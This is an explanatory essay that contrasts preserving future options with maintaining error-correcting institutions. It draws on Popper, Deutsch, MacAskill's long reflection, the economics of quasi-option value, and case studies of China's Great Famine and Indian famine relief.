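# Keeping options open versus keeping error-correcting institutions working

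## What is the difference between open options and working error correction?

Writers on the long-run future often warn against decisions that later generations could not reverse. They usually advise keeping options open, so that later people have as many possible courses of action as the present generation can spare. An older tradition in political philosophy, best known through the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), advises protecting the arrangements through which a society discovers and corrects its mistakes, such as public criticism, free inquiry, and the peaceful removal of governments. The two aims often go together, but a society can achieve either one without the other.

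Two imaginary countries, Veld and Holm, show the difference. Veld has many options but hardly any error correction. It has a full treasury, wide farmland, no binding treaties and no constitution limiting the policies its government can adopt. For ten years its farmers have sprayed a pesticide that seeps into the wells. The government could end the spraying tomorrow at little cost, but the chemist who published the first well readings lost her post, the newspapers print only harvest figures, and the minister of agriculture hears only good news. Holm, a small island, has working error correction but few options. A generation ago it dammed its only river, flooding the valley where most of its good soil lay, and it borrowed so heavily for the dam that it can afford almost nothing else. Its people can decide little except how to ration the water and what to charge for it. They argue about that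 in public every week, hydrologists contradict the water board in print, and at the last election the voters threw out a government over a bad rationing plan.

An *option* is a course of action that is still physically and practically available, whether or not anyone is likely to take it. A ban on the pesticide is an option for Veld even though no official there is about to consider one. An *irreversible decision* is one that nobody can undo, or that people could undo only by making sacrifices nobody would accept. Holm could in principle tear down its dam, but the soil and the money are gone. *Error correction* means noticing that a belief, value or policy is mistaken, and changing it. If a country's citizens all know that a policy is bad but its government continues it, the country has not corrected the error. An *error-correcting institution* is a lasting arrangement, such as a free press,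 a court, an election or scientific criticism, through which people notice and fix mistakes.

It is more useful to count a ban as one of Veld's options, even though everyone who could propose it is afraid to, because a lack of options and a failure to correct errors have different remedies. Giving Holm more options requires finding money, soil or a second river, while getting Veld to stop poisoning its wells requires protecting a chemist. If "option" excluded anything people are too afraid to propose, silencing critics would remove options, and open options would no longer be distinct from working error correction.

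### The four steps of correction

Correction happens in four steps, and each can fail in its own ways. A mistake produces a signal, someone reports it, other people judge the report, and the decision changes.

Some mistakes can't be recognized from their results. The harm may take thirty years to appear, it may look like something else, or the government may have changed too much at once. Popper worried most about the last case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents his argument that when a reform changes many institutions, nobody can tell which change caused which effect, so planners learn nothing reliable from the result. Officials also need something to compare the results with. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper describes a careful reformer who compares the results he expected with the results he achieved. A ministry can't make that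 comparison if it never wrote down what it expected.

Punishment is the obvious way to stop people from reporting problems. During the collectivisation of Soviet agriculture, the leadership suppressed criticism of its programmes while farm output fell steeply and about 10 million people died, partly from starvation and partly because the state killed peasants who resisted. The encyclopedia's article uses this to illustrate Popper's general argument that an authoritarian government, being hostile to public criticism, deprives its own planners of information about the effects of their policies. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch describes a more thorough obstacle than fear. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors had minds capable of innovation but hardly innovated at all, because their upbringing left them psychologically unable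 to depart from custom. Such a society has little need of censors, since almost nobody thinks of a criticism in the first place. Deutsch infers this psychology from the long lack of innovation. He concedes that larger populations also speed up progress, but denies that population has ever been the biggest factor.

Reports are often wrong, and a society that acted on every one would make one error after another, so people have to judge reports before acting on them. In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Deutsch gives the example of a patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. He thinks the patient should ask whether the idea has survived severe attempts to find something wrong with it, by argument and by experiment, and whether those attempts took account of anything unusual in the case. He thinks it is a mistake to ask instead whether the doctor or the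 patient is more likely to be right. Judging fails when people weigh the source and ignore the content, as Veld's minister would if he threw away a well reading because the chemist who took it had once voted for the opposition.

Finally, the verdict has to affect the decision. It may not, either because officials whom nobody can dismiss ignore it or because there is nothing left to change. If a hydrologist proved tomorrow that Holm's dam had been a blunder, the valley would still be under water, even if the whole island agreed with her. At this stage error correction depends on options, because a policy cannot change unless there is an alternative. Options can exist without error correction, though they may then be worth little.

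Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten when the step before it has succeeded. The society then corrects about 66 of every 100 mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). If fear cuts reporting to one case in twenty and the other steps stay the same, it corrects fewer than 4 in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.036). These numbers are invented, and a real society often gets several chances to catch the same mistake. Still, because the success rates multiply, a country with good laboratories and competent ministers can go on poisoning its wells if people are afraid to report it.

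### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for keeping humanity's options open is the *long reflection*, from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It would begin once humanity had reduced existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of its potential, to an acceptable level. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, humanity should then spend a long time working out what is valuable before starting any ambitious and perhaps irreversible project to arrange the universe's resources to suit its values. The proposed lengths differ enormously. Ord suggested centuries or more in his book *The Precipice* (2020), Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda (2019), and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview. The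 length matters less to the argument than the order, in which safety comes first, then reflection, and only then irreversible steps. Critics reply that reaching safety would itself require irreversible decisions.

The proposal is meant to prevent *lock-in*, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is largely settled, though writers disagree on the definition.

The case for waiting is based on human error. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill observes that people in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found their mistakes obvious. He expects that later, wiser people would find any present-day utopia abhorrent too. Popper would have accepted that premise. MacAskill concludes from it that humanity should aim for an intermediate condition he calls *viatopia*,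 a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of viatopia.

Two of MacAskill's comparisons illustrate the difference. A teenager who does not know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. Travellers lost in the wilderness can still see that they should climb to where they can survey the terrain. The education gives the teenager more options, while the climb helps the travellers find out where they are and which path is wrong, without opening any new paths. MacAskill wants both. He lists preserving optionality among the conditions that would help a society steer itself and, as a separate item, collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. He calls the list provisional, and it contains no rule for cases in which one item has to give way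 to another.

MacAskill also thinks Popper's approach is insufficient. Popper recommended that reformers tackle the most urgent problems one at a time, without a blueprint for society as a whole. MacAskill sees much in favour of this, but he expects the arrival of superintelligent AI to bring many huge problems at once. He argues that someone who tackles problems one at a time has no way to rank them and may accept short-term gains that make the long-term future worse.

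### Popper's test and Deutsch's rule

Popper was a *fallibilist*, which means he held that people can be wrong about anything and that no source of knowledge is exempt. He therefore thought philosophers were asking the wrong question when they looked for the most reliable sources of knowledge. He replaced it with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?", which Deutsch quotes in his Nautilus essay.

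Popper made the same exchange in politics. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) complains that the central question since Plato had been who should rule. Plato's answer was the best men, the Athenians' was the people, medieval Christendom's was God through his legitimate representatives, and Marx still saw a choice between workers and capitalists. Popper wanted to ask instead how a state can be set up so that its citizens can get rid of bad rulers without violence. The old question leads people to look for someone fit to be trusted with power, while Popper's is based on the expectation that bad rulers will turn up.

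Popper defends dismissal by majority vote only as the best procedure anyone has yet invented, and does not claim that the majority is usually right. He points out that the Athenians knew a popular vote could hand a leader tyrannical powers, and that they used ostracism to banish a man without trial purely as a precaution. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an article for Der Spiegel, he wrote that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can remove a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. By this test Denmark and Norway were democracies despite their monarchs, and the German Democratic Republic was not one despite its name. The article also explains why the power of dismissal affects a government even before voters use it. A government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content, and loses that incentive when it knows they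 cannot easily do so. A line from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which Bailly quotes in his notes on *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, adds that democracy "permits reform without violence, and so the use of reason in political matters". Where only force can change a policy, people cannot change it by making a good argument against it.

Popper's attack on proportional representation shows how far he separated error correction from choice. He grants that more parties seem to offer more choice and more criticism, but he argues that they also make coalitions inevitable. No partner in a coalition is fully responsible for what the government did, so voters have no one to hold to account. A party that loses 5 or 10% of its vote treats the loss as a temporary drop in popularity, and a leader who has lost his majority may stay in office by bringing in a small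 partner. Voters in a two-party system have fewer options, but a party that suffers a clear defeat has to ask itself what it got wrong. If Popper is right, voters can have more parties to choose from and still have weaker error correction.

He offers no figures for this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in the argument. In the United States, one of his two model cases, a single party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so voters there have trouble assigning blame too. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* adds that the rulers whom voters peacefully remove may be the ones who believe in democracy. Their successors could then abolish elections, and the state would no longer pass Popper's test, so the test has to apply to the next government as well as to the one voters removed.

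Elections can remove rulers, but policies also have to be designed, and for that Popper proposed *piecemeal engineering*, reform by limited steps whose results people can check and correct. The reformer picks a concrete evil such as unemployment, alters or creates one institution, watches what happens and adjusts. Besides the difficulty of untangling causes, Popper had two further reasons for keeping the steps small. First, people in institutions do not behave as the plan requires, so every large plan has unforeseen consequences and the planners end up improvising anyway. Second, a plan for the whole of society concentrates power in few hands, which makes criticism unwelcome when the planners most need it. Popper's method needs some open options, because nobody can readjust an institution that can no longer be changed, and he values those options as a means of learning.

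It is hard to tell which steps are small. While writing *The Open Society*, Popper regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning, which the encyclopedia's article attributes partly to his sympathy for the revolution and partly to how little outsiders then knew. If Popper, who drew the distinction, could misclassify so large a case, the size of a reform is a poor guide on its own. It is much easier to observe whether people are allowed to say in public that the reform is failing.

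Deutsch extends Popper's fallibilism by arguing that even a perfect authority could not relieve anyone of the need to criticise. Someone who believes the pope is infallible under the conditions set by Catholic doctrine must still use their own fallible judgement to decide whether a particular statement met those conditions. People can, however, maintain what Popper called traditions of criticism. Deutsch's examples include free speech, a free press, elections and parliamentary procedure. A tradition of criticism seems paradoxical, because a tradition is a set of ideas that stay the same and criticism is an attempt to change ideas. Deutsch answers that error-correcting institutions also need correcting, and that these traditions last because people keep criticising them and either find no fault or fix the one they find, as when a country extends the vote or abolishes slavery.

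This position leads to a rule about conduct. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Deutsch asks whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, from which all others follow. The podcast episode *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction* traces the idea to the dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. One can doubt that all of morality follows from this imperative and still accept that destroying the means of correction is worse than an ordinary mistake of the same size, because people can still find out what they did after an ordinary mistake.

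Deutsch's rule and the case for keeping options open would lead us to blame different acts. People who care about options will regret Holm's dam most, because it was irreversible. The dam did not break Deutsch's rule, since the islanders can criticise it as freely as before. Dismissing Veld's chemist did break the rule, or began to, although the government could quickly reinstate her.

### Four combinations

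Options can be open or closed, and error correction can work or fail in either case. Examples of all four combinations can be drawn from the two countries.

| | Correction working | Correction failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Options open** | Veld under a new government: inspectors publish the well readings, and districts with bad ones stop spraying | Veld as it is: a ban would cost little, and nobody dares to propose one |
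| **Options closed** | Holm as it is: one dammed river, and a weekly public quarrel over how to share the water | Holm after a coup: the same dammed river, and the hydrologists in jail |

Real societies differ by degree, and the differences vary by subject. A country may correct its medical errors quickly and its military ones hardly ever. It may have closed off its options in farming and kept them all open in education. On Deutsch's account, prehistoric societies resemble Veld because their members had the capacity to live differently, but tradition made them unable to consider it.

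A society can also move from one box of the table to another. Holm's short list of options might grow if one of its quarrelling engineers found a cheap way to desalinate seawater. Deutsch's account of thinking gives some reason to expect this in a society that argues. He says that weighing existing ideas can only refine them or select among them, and that new knowledge comes from guessing at something new and then criticising the guess. Veld's government would only have to let the chemist publish, which looks easier, but the ban on publishing is itself a mistake, and somebody would have to risk reporting it while the ban was in force.

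## What is an open option worth if nobody learns?

The option to ban the pesticide does Veld little good while its government ignores complaints about the wells. Economists have worked out how much value an option gains when its owner will learn something before having to decide. The same calculation gives the value that remains when the owner learns nothing.

The theory comes from disputes over dams and wilderness. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry published another in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). They found that when a development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, the prospect of learning more adds to the value of leaving the land alone for now. Economists call this added value *quasi-option value*. *Option value*, an introductory guide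 on the EA Forum, says that effective altruists also use the idea to argue for reducing existential risk and to choose careers.

### A forest and two decisions

In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) model a decision about a tract of wild land. In the first period, a planner either develops the land or preserves it. Developed land can't be restored, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if he preserved the land in the first. He knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second, because a plant on the land may turn out to be a medicine or useless. Fisher and Hanemann compare a case where he learns nothing before the second decision with one where he learns what those benefits will be. They assume he gets this information whether or not he develops the land in the first period, because it comes from research into the plants rather than from clearing them.

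Let P be the second-period benefit of land that is still wild, and D the second-period benefit of developed land. A planner who preserves now and then learns the truth will pick whichever turns out larger. On average he gets E[max(P, D)], where E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A planner who preserves now and learns nothing has to pick the choice with the better average, and gets max(E[P], E[D]). The first-period benefits cancel, because the land stays wild in both cases. Quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it:

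QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It is never negative, because a planner who has learned something can always ignore it and do what he would have done anyway.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland after the first of two periods. Clearing it then yields a total value of 140. Keeping it for both periods yields 320 if its ecological value is high and 60 if it is low, with equal odds. A planner who won't learn which is true keeps the forest, since the average of 190 is more than 140. If the planner will learn the truth, he can keep the forest when its value is high and clear it when its value is low, which raises the average to 230. The quasi-option value is the difference of 40, and all of it comes from the cases in which he finds that the forest is worth little and clears it. If the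 low value were 150 instead of 60, the quasi-option value would be zero, because he would keep the forest whatever he learned, and in this theory learning has value only when it might change the decision.

The OECD chapter concludes that quasi-option value cannot arise where there is no potential to learn. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that waiting can beat acting now if people expect to decide with better information later or, even without learning, if they expect the action itself to become more beneficial. The post adds that delay often reduces the benefits and sometimes means missing the chance altogether.

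Conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and compares the totals. This understates the case for preserving land because it ignores the planner's ability to act on what he learns later. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) describe quasi-option value as the subsidy for preservation that would lead a planner who ignores future learning to choose as if he had taken it into account. That subsidy may still be too small to make preservation the better choice. In *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to a critic, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible projects are always wrong. If the immediate benefits are large enough, the planner should develop at once, even though he would learn more by waiting.

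Fisher and Hanemann also tried the method on a partly real case. Botanists searching for a wild perennial relative of corn had found one in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. If breeders could transfer the perennial habit to corn, farmers would no longer have to sow it every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, and a 90% chance that developing the land would bring some benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $328 million, because there was some chance that the plant would be worth more than the development. A planner should therefore have left the land alone unless developing it at once brought at least $328 million more in immediate benefits than preserving it. Most of the inputs were assumptions, so the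 result shows that quasi-option value can be large but is weak evidence of how large it usually is.

Estimates from real decisions are rare. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, researchers asked a small sample of 158 people how much they would pay, hypothetically, to improve the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The respondents wanted a discount for committing immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more, and it came to over 75% of what they would pay on average.

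The chapter also quotes a textbook by the economist A. M. Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". They object to estimating it separately and adding it to a forest's other benefits, such as timber and clean water. An analyst can measure it only by comparing a planner who waits, learns and adjusts with one who does not. Two planners may have identical forests and choices, yet only one gets any quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann concede that it is unrealistic to assume information arrives with time, since somebody usually has to look for it and pay for the search.

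### Other meanings of option value

Much of the confusion about option value comes from using one name for several quantities. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the finance version in a 1994 book on investment. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm usually cannot get its money back after building a factory, but can often put off building until it knows more about prices. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the best the firm can do if it may invest now or later and will learn in between, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never.

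Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how quasi-option value differs from the Dixit–Pindyck value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to a decision-maker who postpones the project whether or not they will learn. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what a decision-maker who will learn gains from being allowed to wait. If acting now is better, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, but quasi-option value can still be positive.

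One of Traeger's examples shows how this happens. A project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or 0, with equal chance, so investing today is worth 1 on average. If the firm waits, it learns the payoff and invests only if it is 4, but it discounts later gains. If a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain today, waiting is worth 1.35 with learning and 0.90 without it. The quasi-option value is 0.45, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.35, and the firm should wait. If later gains count for only 60%, waiting is worth 0.90 with learning and 0.60 without it. The quasi-option value is still 0.30, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero and the firm should invest today. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough by itself to justify delay.

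An older meaning comes from the economist Burton Weisbrod, who wrote in 1964 that preserving a place is worth more than what its visitors get from it. Later writers interpreted this as a risk premium, the extra sum a cautious person would pay to guarantee that they could visit. Fisher and Krutilla point out that this premium depends on people's dislike of risk and may be negative overall, since preserving a valley can have its own risks, such as floods or power failures. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on dislike of risk.

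Quasi-option value also differs from the *value of information*, which is the gain from being able to learn when the planner makes the best first move in each case, with learning and without. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) relates the two, and Fisher and Hanemann go through the possibilities. If the planner would preserve the land whether or not he expected to learn, the two values are equal. If he would develop it either way, information is worth nothing to him because it would come too late to use, but the quasi-option value may still be positive because it is defined on the assumption that he preserves the land first. If he would preserve the land only because he expected to learn, information is worth something, but less than the quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is therefore at least as large as the value of information.

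### A plan worth +100 or −80

The models so far cover only a planner who learns nothing and one who learns everything and acts on it. The following example, with invented numbers, covers the cases in between. A society is considering an irreversible plan that will be worth either +100 or −80, with equal chance. Committing now is worth 10 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80). Waiting lowers the payoff by 5 but gives an inquiry time to reach a verdict on the plan. *Signal accuracy*, written q, is the probability that the verdict is right. *Response probability*, written c, is the probability that the society drops the plan if the inquiry warns against it. Otherwise, the plan goes ahead after the wait.

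If every warning went unheeded, waiting would be worth 5, which is the plan's average of 10 less the cost of the delay. Heeding warnings changes this in two ways. Half the time the plan is bad, and a correct warning, which comes with probability q, saves 80. The other half of the time the plan is good, and a false warning, which comes with probability 1 − q, throws away 100. The average effect is c × 0.5 × [80q − 100(1 − q)], which simplifies to c(90q − 50), so that

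value of waiting = 5 + c(90q − 50)

The formula applies when q is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that, false alarms lose more than correct warnings save, so a sensible society would ignore the inquiry, and waiting would be worth 5. A society that always obeyed an inquiry no better than a coin toss would end up with nothing (5 + 45 − 50 = 0).

| Signal accuracy (q) | Response probability (c) | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice |
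|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 40 | 35 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 1 | 27 | 22 | 17 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 16 | 11 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.5, with any c | any | 5 | 0 | 0 | Commit now |
| any | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Commit now |

In every row, the society can still carry out the plan or drop it after the wait, with no physical or legal barrier to either. Yet the value of having kept both choices ranges from 45 down to 5. When nobody learns, or nobody acts on what people have learned, the society would have done better to commit at the start and avoid the losses from waiting.

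If the inquiry is good, even a modest ability to respond makes waiting worthwhile. With a perfect verdict, waiting beats committing once the society heeds more than 12.5% of warnings. With an accuracy of 0.8, the threshold rises to about 23%. Veld would fall short of both thresholds. Suppose, as before, that only 5% of warnings reach the government because of fear. Even if the readings are perfect and the government heeds every warning it receives, waiting is worth 7, compared with 10 for committing at once.

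These results depend partly on the default. In the example, a plan goes ahead unless somebody stops it. If the plan instead lapsed unless somebody acted on a favourable verdict, a society that never responded would lose 5 by waiting and gain nothing, even though it had both options throughout.

Perhaps people who urge caution usually consider the irreversible plan a bad bet from the start. If the payoffs were +80 and −100, the plan would lose 10 on average, and even a society that never learned anything would do best to reject it. The reason would be the poor average, not quasi-option value. Traeger notes about a similar project that the decision-maker can reach the right answer without noticing that postponement is possible. An argument for keeping options open therefore needs a reason beyond the plan being bad, and in this theory that reason is the expectation of learning.

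### A perfect verdict that comes too late

Suppose now that the society commits at once, and a year later a perfect verdict arrives that everybody believes and wants to act on. The plan is irreversible, so it is still worth either 100 or −80, and its average value is still 10. Fisher and Hanemann similarly show that once a planner has developed a whole tract of land, its total expected value is the same whether or not he learns anything afterwards. Holm is in this position with its dam.

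| | Nobody learns | Perfect verdict, always heeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit now** | 10 | 10 |
| **Wait** | 5 | 45 |

In this model, open options and error correction are *complements*, the economists' term for two things that each become more valuable when you have more of the other. Learning adds 40 for a society that has waited and nothing for one that has committed. Waiting gains 35 if the society will learn and loses 5 if it will not. Signal accuracy and response probability are also complements. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 adds 18 to the value of waiting if the society heeds every warning, 9 if it heeds half of them, and nothing if it heeds none.

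Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, also showed that the value of information depends on how much freedom the decision-maker still has to respond. Information is worth at most what perfect information would be worth to someone with full flexibility.

Learning and flexibility can generally be expected to complement each other, but no theorem guarantees that a society which expects to learn more should always commit less now. The original proof covers all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to the area developed. The abstract of *Information and the concept of option value* says that some of the conclusions need modifying when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) take up this more general problem in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They define the *irreversibility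 effect* as the tendency of a decision-maker who expects a more informative signal to stay closer to the most flexible choice. The economist Larry Epstein had argued in 1980 that the effect fails whenever the first choice directly affects later benefits, but they answer that it is much more common than this suggests and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility, as it does in the small table above, and fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

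### One planner and a known list of outcomes

The worked example assumes that planners can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Often they can't. According to the OECD chapter, we have very little idea of the probabilities for global warming, though waiting may at least improve the estimates. But better estimates help only with outcomes that someone has already thought of. If nobody in Veld had imagined that a pesticide could reach the wells, nobody could have calculated the value of finding out.

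With warming, it is also unclear which choice counts as waiting. A government that postpones emissions controls avoids spending money it could never recover, but it allows further warming that may also be irreversible. In the example, a year's delay costs 5 and changes nothing else. The society also gets the inquiry's results whatever it does in the meantime, so the example leaves out dependent learning, in which people learn only by carrying out part of the uncertain plan. The example also gives open options no value apart from learning, though they may have some.

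The payoffs also require agreement about what is good. Everyone in the example accepts that +100 is a success and −80 a failure, and a verdict is accurate if it correctly predicts which will happen. The long reflection, however, is supposed to settle what is valuable. One could treat a moral question as another uncertain fact and let q be the chance of answering it correctly, but people who disagree about values would also disagree about whether an inquiry had answered it correctly.

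Finally, the theory assumes a single decision-maker who receives the news, makes the choice and cares about the result. Fisher and Hanemann suggest estimating quasi-option value by asking a planner how much he would pay for information about the land's future benefits, assuming he had not yet developed it. In Veld, nobody could answer for everyone involved, because the chemist has the readings, the minister makes the decision, and other people drink the water. The example represents all the relations between them with one number, the response probability, and keeps it fixed during the wait. In a real country it can change, because a government that delays a decision for thirty years may build better laboratories or dismiss the people who work in them.

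## Can a society keep its options and stop noticing its mistakes?

A government can lower the response probability, the chance that its society acts on a warning, without giving up any course of action. Officials may suppress or falsify reports of failure. Rulers may be free to change course but face no pressure to do so. A society may raise or design its successors to approve of whatever already exists. Or people may come to think so much alike that nobody thinks of the criticism. Good historical evidence exists on false reports and on rulers who face no pressure. The idea of designed successors is speculative, and the evidence on people coming to think alike is recent and mixed.

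### Grain and false reports in China

The famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the Chinese countryside, more than any other famine in history. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, a government campaign that moved labour and land out of farming to build up industry. Scholars broadly agree that the 1959 harvest was poor and that the state then took too much of it from the villages. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that these two facts cannot explain the famine by themselves, because the villages as a whole still had enough food.

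A person needed an estimated 804 calories a day on average to stay alive, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. After the state collected its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside kept about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the survival level. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest to reduce the average to that level, and the reported share was far lower. Since people still starved, some villages must have had much more food than others.

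Meng and colleagues trace this inequality to the way the state collected grain. Officials fixed each region's delivery in advance, using an estimate of the coming harvest. Checking a past harvest often took more than a year, so the estimate usually came from figures at least two years old. Productive regions had to deliver a larger share, and the amount stayed the same even if the harvest failed. The researchers illustrate the effect with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive.

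| | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Grain the state takes or supplies | Left after a normal harvest | Left after a poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | −106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | −29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | +134 | 134 | 134 |

After the poor harvest, the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, yet people starve in region A, which grew the most. Similarly, Chinese provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine, but in no other years.

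Meng and colleagues estimated how many deaths inflexible collection caused by relating each province's death rate to the gap between its expected and actual harvests. They then calculated how many people would have died if the gap had been zero everywhere, which would have had the same effect as collectors adjusting to what farmers actually grew. By this calculation, inflexible collection accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. Meng and colleagues call this model-based figure crude, but the pattern behind it is better supported. Officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, so the researchers reconstructed production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the pattern at county level by using the 1990 census to count survivors born around the famine years.

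A rigid quota is a different problem from a suppressed report. China's government would have been slow to learn of a bad harvest even if everyone had told the truth, because war had wrecked the transport network, most villages had no telephone or telegraph, and the bureaucracy was short of staff. The leadership made matters worse. Its purges of 1957 sent many capable officials to re-education, which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest, and Mao and his followers refused to believe local leaders who reported low production. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a meeting in Lushan. He is the only high-level leader known to have done so, and the state disregarded what he said when it set that year's collection. Meng and colleagues take these details from historians and do not estimate how many people would have lived if the leadership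 had believed him.

False reports also gave the government a reason to ignore true ones. Local leaders understated their harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and overstated them when they had a target to meet or hoped for promotion. A fixed quota reduced the reward for lying, but it also stayed the same when a leader honestly reported a failed harvest.

The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It cut city rations, let households store and cook their own food again, and sometimes overlooked the black market. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up thirty million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. It had been adding four or five million tons a year to those reserves as insurance against natural disasters. The leadership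 could therefore have released grain, stopped exporting it or collected less of it at any point while people were starving.

China's government lowered its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and the country had no further famine. But the government still did not allow criticism. It publicly blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and it restricted reports of how many people had died. A government can evidently correct a policy after a disaster this large without restoring the means people could have used to warn it earlier.

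### Who presses the government?

Peng's colleagues heard his warning and could safely ignore it. Local officials in colonial India had even clearer instructions in the Famine Codes, which the British administration issued after 1880. The codes told them to watch for signs such as falling harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with food and public works. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. The people who needed relief had no vote with which to punish officials who didn't follow the codes.

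The economist Amartya Sen, who witnessed the famine of 1943 as a child, drew a general claim from this contrast in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999): no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent and democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that governments can easily prevent famines if they make a serious effort, for instance by giving work to people who have lost their incomes so they can buy food, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make that effort. India's famines stopped after independence, and Botswana and Zimbabwe, also poor, avoided famine in the early 1980s. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but during its famine its faulty policies remained "uncorrected for three full years" because no opposition party or free newspaper could attack them.

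China and India differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of newspapers. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Besley and Burgess compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All had elected governments, a relatively free press and a public system for distributing grain, but some had far more newspaper readers than others. They tested whether state governments distributed more food after a bad harvest where newspaper circulation was higher. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected all states in the same year, so the result could not be explained merely by some states always being richer or more generous.

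When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation raised its public food distribution by 1%, while a state with higher circulation than three quarters of the others raised it by 2.28%. States with higher circulation also spent more on flood relief. State income had no measurable effect on either kind of help. Governments distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years just before them, and they responded more strongly to bad harvests and floods where turnout had been high.

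Besley and Burgess give two reasons to doubt that newspaper readership is just a sign of an educated or well-organised population, which would get more help anyway. First, only newspapers in local languages had the effect, while those in English and Hindi, which had national coverage, had none. A general difference in education would probably have shown up in all three. Second, the effect became larger when they replaced each state's actual circulation with a figure predicted from who owned its newspapers, since papers owned by political parties sold worse. This check works only if ownership influences relief through circulation alone, which is plausible but hard to prove.

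Besley and Burgess explain the pattern with a model of three kinds of politician. Altruists always help people in need, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists help if voters will hear about it. More newspapers make voters more likely to hear, so the opportunists try harder. The results fit this model, but the study measured grain, spending and circulation, not politicians' motives or deaths. Every state in the sample had elections and newspapers, so the study is evidence that a better-informed public gets more help from an elected government, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a government closes the newspapers.

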